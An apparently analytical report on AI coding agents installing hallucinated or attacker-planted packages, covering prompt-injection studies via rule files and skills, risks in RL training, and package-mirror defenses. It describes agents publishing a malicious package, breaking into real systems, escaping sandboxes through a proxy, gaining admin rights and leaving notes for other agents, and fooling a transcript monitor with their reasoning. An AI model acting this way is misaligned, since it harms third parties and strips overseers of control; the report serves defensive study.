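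The researchers used an automated search to find effective wording, then tested it across eight agent frameworks and 13 models. They put the false packages, which only printed a message, on a private copy of PyPI. They did not install the packages in advance, so an agent had to install one before its code could use it. They turned off all requests for human approval.

The study measured how often the agent's code imported the false package and how often that code then ran and used it. The table shows averages over five Python packages for agents other than the one used to develop the wording.

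| Agent and model | Imported the false package | Ran code that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 88% | 87% |
| Cursor, automatic | 84% | 83% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 49% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 76% | 74% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 43% |

The two columns use slightly different sets of tasks. The first counts only tasks in which the agent normally imports the real package, and the second also requires that its normal code runs.

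Within the same agent framework, more capable models were more likely to follow the planted text. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because these models follow instructions more faithfully, including those in rule files. Very popular packages were harder to replace. GPT-5.5 imported the false version of `pandas` in 98 percent of tasks but the false `numpy` in 39 percent.

The researchers found that Claude Code used the false package in 27 of the 87 `numpy` tasks. In three of those 27, it recognised the text as an attack but followed it anyway because it came from the rule file.

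The other 60 tasks ended safely. In 16, Claude Code recognised the manipulation and refused. In 11, it used the real package without commenting on the planted text. In the remaining 33, it wrote code that imported `numpy_hl`, but when the import failed, it went back to `numpy` instead of installing the false package, which was available. The error protected the user in these 33 tasks, but the import would have worked if the false package had already been on the machine.

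Automated detectors gave limited protection. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 clean rule files and 100 that contained the planted text. The detector that missed the fewest planted files missed 20 percent of them and wrongly flagged 34 percent of the clean ones. Another missed 21 percent and wrongly flagged 11 percent. Rule files are hard to screen because legitimate ones also consist of instructions to an agent.

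### Shared skills

Shared skills can have the same effect. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, changed skills to promote a package of the attacker's choice and tested five small and mid-sized open-weight models. The chosen package appeared in 21 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The study measured how often models named the package and did not have agents install anything.

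Some simpler attempts failed. When a skill openly recommended `requets`, a misspelling of `requests`, two of the five models never used it, probably because they corrected the spelling. The attack worked on these models too when the researchers used automatically improved wording. It stopped working when they removed the package name from the skill or disguised it heavily, so looking for unfamiliar package names is a sensible part of reviewing a skill.

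That review would not catch the method in *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), because the altered skills named no package and contained no openly hostile instruction. They encouraged the model to be more speculative, which made it invent more package names for slopsquatters to register.

This study also tested working agents. The table shows how often the agent took each action on a nonexistent package, with an ordinary skill and with the altered one.

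| Agent | Named one | Proposed installing one | Ran the install command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2% → 84% | 3% → 88% | 3% → 91% |
| OpenCode | 1% → 66% | 0% → 61% | 1% → 60% |
| OpenHands | 1% → 81% | 1% → 76% | 1% → 82% |

The researchers measured each column on a separate set of tasks, which is why the rate of running install commands could be higher than the rate of naming false packages. They registered none of the names, so these commands would have failed. With a less conspicuous version of the skill, agents ran such commands in 28 to 43 percent of cases.

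The Claude Code row probably does not describe Anthropic's models, because the study's default model was Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an older open model, and the study named no other model for this test. With the same kind of skill, GPT-5 named a false package in 29 percent of its answers, up from 1 percent.

Reviewers and scanners missed much of this. In a small blind test, ten computer science students all said they would enable the less conspicuous skill, and all said the same of the ordinary one. Only one of six scanners detected the stronger version, and the researchers then found wording that it missed too. Liu and colleagues had similar results with most scanners. A service that ran their skill in a sandbox and monitored its behaviour flagged it as malicious, but rated a revised version only as suspicious.

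Hsu and colleagues also report that checking whether packages exist barely helped. With the check, 51 percent of answers with install commands still included a package missing from PyPI, about the same as without it. The check they tested evidently did not block missing names, because one that blocked them all would have reduced the figure to zero, as an allowlist did.

### How far the tests predict ordinary use

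Most of these figures measure what agents do when they encounter an attack, not how often they encounter one. To use invented numbers, if one project in 10,000 had malicious setup instructions and an agent followed them half the time, it would install something malicious in one of every 20,000 setups. Nobody has measured well how often agents encounter such instructions, and the rate depends heavily on whether a developer works on familiar projects or downloads strangers' code.

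The rates for rule files and skills are also close to a worst case, because the researchers searched for wording that worked and disabled human approval. Most of their tasks asked for a short program from scratch, so there was less surrounding code to dilute the planted text than in a large project. When Wang and colleagues tested 43 tasks that involved changing several files in a real project, the agent imported the false package less often, in 19 percent of tasks. The setup tests used plainer traps and a realistic request, so they are better evidence about everyday work, but each kind of registry trap appeared in only one or two projects.

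Agents did much better when there was no trap. In one control test from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the project's code imported Celery, a popular Python library, but its documents did not say which package to install. All seven models worked out the right name in every run. This fits the low rates of invented names found for familiar libraries, though one popular library is an easy test.

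The ordinary-skill results from Hsu and colleagues give the closest estimate of how often agents make unprompted mistakes. Agents ran an install command for a nonexistent package in 1 to 3 percent of cases. That rate is low for one task but could add up over thousands. It probably reflects the older Qwen model, so newer models may do better.

Agents can also fetch the wrong code after an ordinary request, without being misled by a hostile document, when they have to guess part of a name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), users asked coding assistants to download a recently popular GitHub project without naming its owner. In 7 to 20 of every 20 runs, depending on the assistant, the assistants guessed the wrong owner and fetched a copy that the researchers had put under that name. Package names on PyPI do not include an owner, so these rates do not carry over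 directly to PyPI.

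## What follows when agents install packages during training or testing?

AI companies train and test coding agents on huge numbers of tasks. Much of the training is reinforcement learning: a model attempts a task, an automatic check gives the attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Across so many runs, even a rare installation error will happen often. Besides affecting the machine, the error can affect test scores and rewards, because they depend on what the agent installed.

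### How rare errors add up

As an illustration, suppose a company carries out a million runs and the agent installs two packages in each. If 1 percent of the names are invented, the registry receives

1,000,000 × 2 × 0.01 = 20,000

requests for packages that do not exist. They all fail as long as nobody has registered the names. If an attacker registers one name that accounts for 0.5 percent of these requests, the attacker's code runs 20,000 × 0.005 = 100 times.

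The inputs are invented but plausible. The 1 percent rate is at the low end of what Hsu and colleagues found for agents with an ordinary skill file. In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 605 distinct false names a total of 1,098 times, so each name made up an average of about 0.17 percent of the total. A name that recurs three times as often as the average would reach 0.5 percent.

A million runs is not many for a leading AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported searching about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for signs of internet access. The transcripts came from training, tests and other internal work, and many probably involved no package installation.

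The result is proportional to each input. If the tasks need only popular libraries, the rate of invented names may be close to zero, as it was in Hillah and colleagues' first test. If every package is already in the sandbox and the agent installs nothing, the result is zero.

The 100 installations would not be spread evenly across tasks, because in reinforcement learning an agent attempts the same task many times, and false names often recur when a prompt is repeated. If the agent attempted one task 500 times and installed a package with the same false name in a fifth of the attempts, that task alone would produce 100 installations.

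Clustering also affects smaller operators. On the same assumptions, 10,000 runs lead to an average of one installation of the attacker's package. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one installation would be about 63 percent. If they cluster in a few tasks, the chance is lower, but an operator who uses one of those tasks will get many installations at once.

Packages also get installed before any run begins. A coding task needs an environment, which is a copy of a software project with its dependencies installed and its tests ready to run. Developers usually save the environment as an image and start every run from a fresh copy of it. Agent systems such as Repo2Run and SetupX, which Matter tested, now build some of these environments. If an agent installs a malicious package while building the image, every copy will contain it, so one mistake could affect 1,000 runs. This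 follows from how images work, but no published incident of this kind involves an invented package name.

### Credentials and shared machines

The damage a hostile package can do depends on what it can reach from the sandbox. Attacks on ordinary software projects show the risk. According to PyPI, the attack on litellm and a similar one on another Python package, telnyx, began when a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy, exposed an API token. The token let the attackers put malware into packages that other people trusted.

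Systems for training and testing agents hold credentials too. The agent's software needs credentials to access a model, and may need others for a private registry or a code host. If these are inside the sandbox, any package the agent installs can read them. There is no public case of an invented package name leading to such a theft from a training system, so this risk is an inference from attacks on other systems.

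Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to keep the model's API keys out of the sandbox, to block every connection except the one to the model by default, and to verify this setup before every test. The check matters because a sandbox may be less closed than its operator believes. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found several configuration mistakes that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

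Runs may also share a machine or a store of downloaded packages. If one run can write to a store that others read from, a bad package can spread to runs whose agents made no mistake, as tampered files spread through shared storage in the TanStack attack. Whether this could happen in a training system depends on how its operator has separated the runs.

### Scores that depend on the date

Harmless packages can also distort a test. An install command without a version fetches the newest release, so the same command may install different code in March and in October. For example, version 2.0 of the numerical library NumPy removed the name `np.float_`, so a program that uses this name works with NumPy 1.26 but crashes with 2.0.

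Suppose a test has 500 tasks and a new release of a package breaks 10 that a model used to solve. The model's score falls by two percentage points. If a company tested its old model before the release and its new model afterwards, the new model would look two points worse than it is. A release can also raise scores, for instance by fixing a bug that agents had to work around. Releases certainly cause these shifts, but their size varies from test to test, and they disappear if every run uses the same package versions.

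During training, the same change means that a correct solution earns no reward. More seriously, it can leave a task with no honest solution. Anthropic reports that environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models. In April 2026 it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It does not attribute these problems to package changes, which are only one possible cause of a broken task.

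### When a package changes the reward

In many coding tasks, the reward depends on whether the project's tests pass. These tests usually run in the environment where the agent installed its packages, so a package can change the result even if the agent's code hasn't improved. For example, the testing tool pytest automatically loads extensions from installed packages, and these can change which tests run and how pytest reports them.

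An attacker could exploit this, but an agent can also produce the same effect on its own. The agents in Matter's study wrote their fake packages to make tests pass, and training that rewarded passing tests would have encouraged them to do so.

Some common training methods compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of all attempts

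A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, of which two solve the task and score 1 and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25. Suppose instead that in one of the failed attempts the agent had installed a package that makes every test pass. That attempt would score 1, the average would rise to 0.375, and the attempt's advantage would be +0.625, the same as for the two real solutions. Training would then reinforce everything the agent did in that attempt, including the install command.

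This route is an inference, because none of the incidents described so far involved a package that changed a reward. Its last step, in which a model learns from a faulty reward, is well documented. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company later trained another model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward.

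### Learning to guess

When an agent tries to install a package under an unregistered name, the install fails within seconds and the agent can try another name. If the reward depends only on the final tests, an agent that guesses three names and gets the third one right scores as well as one that first looked up the correct package. Guessing may even score better when time or the number of steps is limited. The operator also discards the sandbox after the run, so harm done by a wrong package never lowers the reward. Training could therefore encourage careless installation without anyone intending it.

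This is also an inference. None of the agent studies in this report tested it directly by comparing how a model installs packages before and after such training.

The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's review of the training of Claude Mythos 5, which looked for episodes in which the model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. In 42 percent of these episodes, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for this. An agent that skips a package check because only the final result counts would be reasoning similarly. But the share of such episodes fell from 3.4 percent early in training to 2.0 percent late, which suggests that the rewards did not consistently encourage this reasoning.

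### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI while Anthropic was testing it with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular had built the exercise around a fictional firm. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as it usually does when measuring what a model can do.

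According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

During the exercise, the model found what looked like the firm's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it registered the name, the firm's machines would install whatever it published. Anthropic says this may have been the intended solution. In a sealed exercise with its own copy of PyPI, the plan would have affected nobody outside it.

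The false name came from the exercise document, not the model, so the case is not evidence of how often models invent packages, and it is not slopsquatting as this report defines it. The model was in the attacker's position and exploited an unclaimed name in written instructions. Hertz found the same mistake on real companies' websites.

The run lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the internet at about action 30, settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, and published the package at about action 1,400. Anthropic said in July that a human participant would probably have realised long before then that this was no longer an exercise.

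Fifteen systems outside the exercise installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner was a sandbox built to run suspicious code, but it held credentials that the package could reach, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out.

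### How long it was public

The package was available for less than an hour, according to a correction Anthropic made on 10 September. Anthropic had first given the figure as roughly an hour in its July account, then as about 90 minutes in the September reassessment that it later corrected.

PyPI's public records suggest an even shorter time. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, confirmed another researcher's guess that the package was `mlflow-ui`, which resembles the name of the popular machine-learning tool `mlflow`. The records show that the package appeared on 18 July, that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, and that pip downloaded it 19 times that day. Those downloads could have come from 15 systems, since the model published three versions and a scanner may have fetched more than one.

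The date had not been public before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) lists the case under 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it.

PyPI stopped the package quickly, but Anthropic did not notice until 24 July that its own model had published it. The company found the run while reviewing 141,006 test runs, which it began doing after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment. The review found six runs in which Claude models had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500, so a spot check of a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed them all.

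### Anthropic's first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and security exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic considered the model's false belief that it was in a simulation arguably reasonable, but also said that the model fell short of how it should behave by putting so much effort into publishing the package.

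The July account already contained evidence against this reading. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and partly because the machines' clocks correctly showed the year 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for participants in the exercise.

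### The reassessment in September

Anthropic changed its view after studying the transcript in more detail. It now says it relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. It also says the model showed biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when that could cause harm.

To test for bias, the researchers showed each result from the model's tools separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies recognised 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. While working on the task, the original model had clearly said so only about 1 percent of the time.

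The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

Another experiment tested whether stronger evidence would have stopped the model. The researchers went back to the point where it committed to the plan, edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real, and let the model continue. It said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent, but it carried on with the attack in about 45 percent, as before. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because a model that attacks only out of a mistaken belief should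 attack less when it begins to doubt that belief.

However, when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 percent of these continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Reminders had a short-lived effect. When the researchers told the model to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped in 90 percent of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent after three more turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. A rule about which registries an agent may use could lose its effect in the same way if it appears only at the start of a long run, though the researchers did not test installation rules.

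It remains unclear what the model actually believed. Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was dishonest. Tools for reading a model's internal activity showed signs of doubt in 19 percent of the actions where it called the environment simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, however, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The company also used other language models to classify most of the answers. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the edited transcripts, than in any single percentage.

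The faults Anthropic describes are serious but narrow. The model kept working on its assigned exercise, did not try to hide its actions, and did not coordinate with other agents. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out an attack and the normal safeguards are on.

### How much was the test environment to blame?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places the blame mainly on the companies that build tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in test runs that its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by the same partner, and the article concludes that they were one failure in the supply of tests rather than four failures of models. Anthropic agrees that a properly closed environment would have prevented all four.

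In another of the incidents, a different Claude model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name. This may have been luck, because when the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

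A separate test makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for another capture-the-flag exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

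### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic recreated the situation in simulations. In one, the model faced a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the permitted systems. In another, it had an ordinary programming or data task that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in the first simulation and tried to leave the sandbox in the second.

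| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 has by far the highest figure in the first column. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than several older models. The newest models did best in the second column. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher figure in Anthropic's own results.

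The 82 percent is the share of runs in which Mythos 5 took any severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Anthropic says the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use.

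Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. That conclusion was justified if the simulation contained clear signs, such as messages that obviously came from a language model. The results don't show how often the same models would mistake the real internet for a simulation. Acting harmfully whenever a situation seems simulated is still risky for a model that can't reliably tell the difference.

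### What may have caused the behaviour

Anthropic searched its training records for an explanation and found no single cause. One possible cause is that many training environments really are simulations. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or program was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and justified this by saying it was in a sandbox. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating websites and programs on a screen, and some of those tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Anthropic suspects that such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

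When an agent installs a package during training, it works in a sandbox that its operator will soon discard, but the registry it contacts may be the real one, with packages published by strangers. An agent that has learned to treat everything in a sandbox as simulated would be wrong about a real registry. Nobody has tested whether models make this error when they install packages.

There is better evidence for a remedy, which is to train the model on deliberately impossible tasks. Anthropic had built some of these and rewarded the model only for accepting that the task was impossible and not trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it more useful. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training an unfinished copy of Mythos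 5 with a wider set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released model scored 4.1.

Matter's best result also came from an agent that had a clear way to stop and report the problem. In the incident with the other Claude model, the trouble began when the exercise shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack. When the researchers replayed that point with a new instruction that let the model end an impossible task without a penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. An agent that cannot find a package may also need permission to stop.

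Some, but not all, kinds of monitoring could have caught the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably detect such behaviour. An existing monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

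Nearly all of this analysis comes from Anthropic, whose model caused the incident. Anthropic has published the transcript, so outsiders can check part of the analysis. It has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by early December 2026. METR's October publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), instead assessed Anthropic's August risk report and relied on that report alone.

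## What does a package mirror protect against?

A package mirror inside a company's network lets a sandbox install packages without contacting PyPI or npm, but it can keep malicious packages out only if the operator restricts what it holds. A mirror that fetches whatever its users request will deliver an attacker's package just as PyPI would. A mirror limited to approved packages, or to packages released before a certain date, can keep that package out, but it will also lack some packages that agents legitimately need.

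### A cache that fetches on request

A pull-through cache starts empty. The first time somebody requests a package, the cache downloads it from the public registry, passes it on and keeps a copy for later requests. JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, part of the manual for a product called Artifactory, calls this a proxy and reserves the word "mirror" for a server that copies packages in advance.

A pull-through cache stores whatever packages its users request from the public registry, and nobody selects them beforehand. It can deliver any package on that registry, from anyone able to publish there. It needs little upkeep beyond disk space and software updates. Many of its benefits are unrelated to security. Google Cloud, which sells such a cache, lists faster downloads, lower data costs and continued access when the public registry is down.

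### A list of approved packages

A curated repository offers only packages that an administrator has approved. Posit's *Curated PyPI Sources* describes one in which the administrator uploads a date and a text file that lists one package per line. The repository then offers those packages as they stood on PyPI on that date. To approve another package or a newer version, the administrator edits the file, previews the result and uploads it again.

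An administrator can mistakenly write this file so that it admits more versions than intended. A line with only a package name admits every version that existed on the chosen date. If two lines name the same package, Posit's software admits any version that matches either one. Suppose one line allows `tensorflow` from version 2.0.0 up to 3.0.0, and the administrator learns that 2.4.2 is bad. A separate line excluding 2.4.2 would not block it, because the first line still admits it, and the new line would also admit every version outside the range. The exclusion works only if it is on the same line as the range.

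Missing packages are the larger drawback. PyPI had 736,344 packages in March 2026, more than twice as many as in 2021, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026). A list of 2,000 approved packages would cover less than 0.3 percent of them. The list also has to include all the approved packages' dependencies. *Package Indexes*, from the manual for Pipenv, another Python package manager, warns that installation fails if a replacement registry lacks a dependency. Since the average npm package relies on dozens of others, approving one package can mean reviewing many.

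In Matter's tests, agents that could not obtain a package usually wrote a fake one and reported success. A curated repository therefore works better if agents can report a missing package and somebody reads the reports.

### A registry as it stood on one date

A dated snapshot shows the public registry as it was on a particular day. The operator chooses only the date, so the snapshot contains whatever anyone had published by then, and nobody has reviewed it. The operator maintains it mostly by moving the date forward from time to time. Until then, users lack all newer packages and versions, including security fixes.

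An operator could make a snapshot by copying the whole registry, but that takes a lot of storage. An old copy of PyPI's statistics page lists a total of 21 terabytes, and the registry has grown since. OpenDev, which runs development servers for open-source projects, used to keep a complete mirror. One of its administrators wrote in the discussion of *PEP 833* that the mirror grew at least tenfold within months after AI projects began uploading huge files. OpenDev now runs a caching proxy instead.

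Posit avoids this by storing a record of what existed on each date and downloading files only when somebody requests them. It checks PyPI for changes every business day, but the newest version of a package can take several days to appear.

### Four requests through each mirror

The differences are easiest to see by sending the same requests through all three designs. Suppose a company's agents can install packages only from its mirror, which also holds the company's private packages. The table covers these four cases:

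- An agent requests `huggingface-cli` before anyone has registered that name.
- An agent requests `huggingface-cli` after Bar Lanyado has registered it. His package was harmless, but here it stands in for an attacker's.
- An agent requests `litellm` without a version, just after the malicious version 1.82.8 has appeared.
- An agent requests a private package. The company has versions 1.1 and 2.1, and a stranger has published a version 3.0 under the same name on the public registry. The version numbers come from AWS's *Editing package origin controls*.

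| Request | Pull-through cache | Curated repository | Dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, unregistered | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Invented name, registered by an attacker | Installs the attacker's package | Fails, unless somebody approved the package | Fails only if the attacker registered the name after the snapshot date |
| New poisoned version of a genuine package | Installs the poisoned version | Installs the last approved version | Installs an older version if the snapshot predates the poisoned one |
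| Private name that also exists publicly | Installs 2.1 or 3.0, depending on the settings | Installs 2.1 | Installs 2.1 if the snapshot predates 3.0, and otherwise depends on the settings |

An unregistered package name fails to install with or without a mirror, but a pull-through cache first looks it up on the public registry. The name then appears in that registry's log of failed lookups, which would be valuable to an attacker. JFrog's software stores the "not found" answer for 30 minutes by default, so a newly registered package may take that long to become available through the cache.

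Once an attacker has registered a hallucinated package name, a pull-through cache that has no copy of the package downloads it from PyPI and delivers it without checking whether it is the one the user needed. By default, JFrog's software also keeps unused files indefinitely, so the malicious package may remain available inside the company after PyPI has removed it.

A snapshot blocks only packages that attackers register after the snapshot is taken. About 1 percent of the names models invented in Churilov's study had been registered six months later. A snapshot from the day before the study began would have excluded all of those packages, but it would have included every hostile package already on PyPI that day. A curated repository excludes both kinds if reviewers check more than whether a package exists.

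The poisoned version of litellm reaches users of a pull-through cache as soon as the cache updates its list of available versions. By default, Google Cloud updates these lists once they are more than five minutes old for npm and one hour old for Python. This delay is too short to give much protection. It also applies to removals, so the cache may still list a bad version for up to an hour after PyPI deletes it.

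A curated repository that lists exact versions blocks a malicious version of an approved package if that version isn't on the list. In an AWS demonstration, a developer who requests a newer version of an approved package gets an error. The protection is weaker if the list gives only package names, because each update then brings in every version published since the previous update.

A snapshot excludes a malicious version only if it was made before that version was published or after it was removed. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was available for only minutes on a Saturday, so Posit's next snapshot would probably not have included it. Snapshots can also keep versions that PyPI has since deleted, and Posit advises administrators who need one to choose a date when it still existed. Malware would remain available in the same way, unless the mirror's operator removed it separately.

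For the private package, the result depends on how the mirror combines private and public packages. AWS has the strictest default of the products described here. If a company publishes a name in its own repository first, AWS blocks public versions of that name, so version 3.0 never gets in. The company has to turn this on for packages that were in the repository before about May 2022. Posit uses whichever source the administrator has put first. Google Cloud lets a company give its private packages priority, but warns that a request that doesn't specify a version may return the newest one regardless of priority. This is a serious limit because agents and people often leave the version out.

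### Adding a registry and replacing one

The table assumes that the package manager contacts only the mirror. With pip, that is true if the mirror is set with `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI, but not if it is set with `--extra-index-url`, which only adds to it. In the second case, pip searches both registries and, as in dependency confusion, normally installs the highest version it finds. Users can then still install any package the administrator left out of a curated mirror.

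The package manager uv instead searches the registries in order and stops at the first one that has the package, according to Astral's *Package indexes*. It tries PyPI last, unless the user makes another registry the default. This protects private packages, because uv finds them on the company's mirror and never looks at a stranger's version. It does not protect against slopsquatting. If the mirror lacks an invented name, it returns a "404 Not Found" error, and uv always tries the next registry after that error.

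The table shows what each set-up installs when the mirror is a curated repository that holds the private package.

| Set-up | Invented name that an attacker has registered on PyPI | Private package (2.1 on the mirror, 3.0 on PyPI) |
|---|---|---|
| pip, mirror replaces PyPI | Nothing | 2.1 |
| pip, mirror added to PyPI | The attacker's package | 3.0 |
| uv, mirror replaces PyPI | Nothing | 2.1 |
| uv, mirror added to PyPI | The attacker's package | 2.1 |

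Cargo, Rust's package manager, makes it harder to confuse a mirror with a private registry. According to Cargo's *Source Replacement*, a server that replaces the public registry may omit packages but may not add any. A company's private packages therefore need a separate registry with its own settings.

A package manager that contacts only the company's server may still receive packages from PyPI, because the server can forward requests there. GitLab's *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org* describes a private registry that, by default, forwarded requests for any package it did not have. The proposal was to turn forwarding off unless an administrator enabled it. Anyone who sets up a mirror to keep invented names out should test that a request for a package that exists on PyPI but not on the mirror fails.

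An agent can also choose another registry itself. In the setup tests, most agents installed packages from a stranger's registry because a project's instructions called for it, and the same install command would bypass a mirror. JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases* notes that companies can block direct downloads from the public registry at the network level. For agents, a rule that blocks every address except the mirror's is safer, because it also blocks registries that nobody thought to list.

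### Agents can attack the mirror

A mirror is a program that every sandbox can contact. It often has user accounts and administrator functions, and a pull-through cache also needs an internet connection. An agent that cannot reach the internet directly may therefore be able to reach it through the mirror.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, models could use the network only to install packages through a proxy of this kind, an internal copy of Artifactory (OpenAI, 2026). In July 2026, models under test used a previously unknown flaw in the proxy to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has fixed the flaw.

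The proxy had a sensible purpose. According to OpenAI's technical report, some training and test runs needed to install packages, and internal mirrors let them do so without contacting public registries. The escape involved no invented package names or hostile packages, so better control over the mirror's contents would not have prevented it.

Agents had misused the mirror two months earlier without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given many runs the same account, which could both read from the mirror and write to it. In May, an agent that could not download a file it needed left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. In early July, heavy use by agents put the mirror out of service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. Anyone with those rights could in principle replace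 packages that other runs later install.

The July escape happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards turned off. In later experiments, OpenAI found that models attacked its infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and instructions of its ordinary product. The May notes are more relevant to everyday work because they began in training tasks unrelated to hacking, one of which needed a protein database that the agent could not reach.

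### Limiting what the mirror can do

Agents need to download packages from a mirror, but not to upload anything. A read-only account would have prevented the notes that agents left in May. The restriction has to cover the whole server. JFrog's software accepts no uploads into its cache of public packages, but other parts of the same server can accept them.

Read-only access may not keep runs separate. OpenAI withdrew the shared account from new runs in early July, and within days agents found another way to leave messages on a mirror. If runs must not influence each other, each can have its own copy of the packages, though this takes more storage.

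For high-risk work, such as tests of hacking ability, the mirror should not fetch anything from the internet while agents are using it. JFrog's software has an "Offline" setting that limits a cache to the files it already holds. A pull-through cache then behaves somewhat like a snapshot, except that it contains only what earlier users requested, including any hostile packages. OpenAI now bars its high-risk research from any direct or indirect internet access. It decides case by case whether other research may fetch live web pages through an internal cache. Those rules concern web content, but the same reasoning applies to packages.

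The "Offline" setting is part of the mirror, so an agent that takes control of the mirror may be able to switch it off. A separate firewall should therefore block the mirror's own route to the internet, and neither the mirror nor the agents should be able to change the firewall's rules. OpenAI now applies this principle by putting two independent network barriers around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines, so that a single failure does not open a way out.

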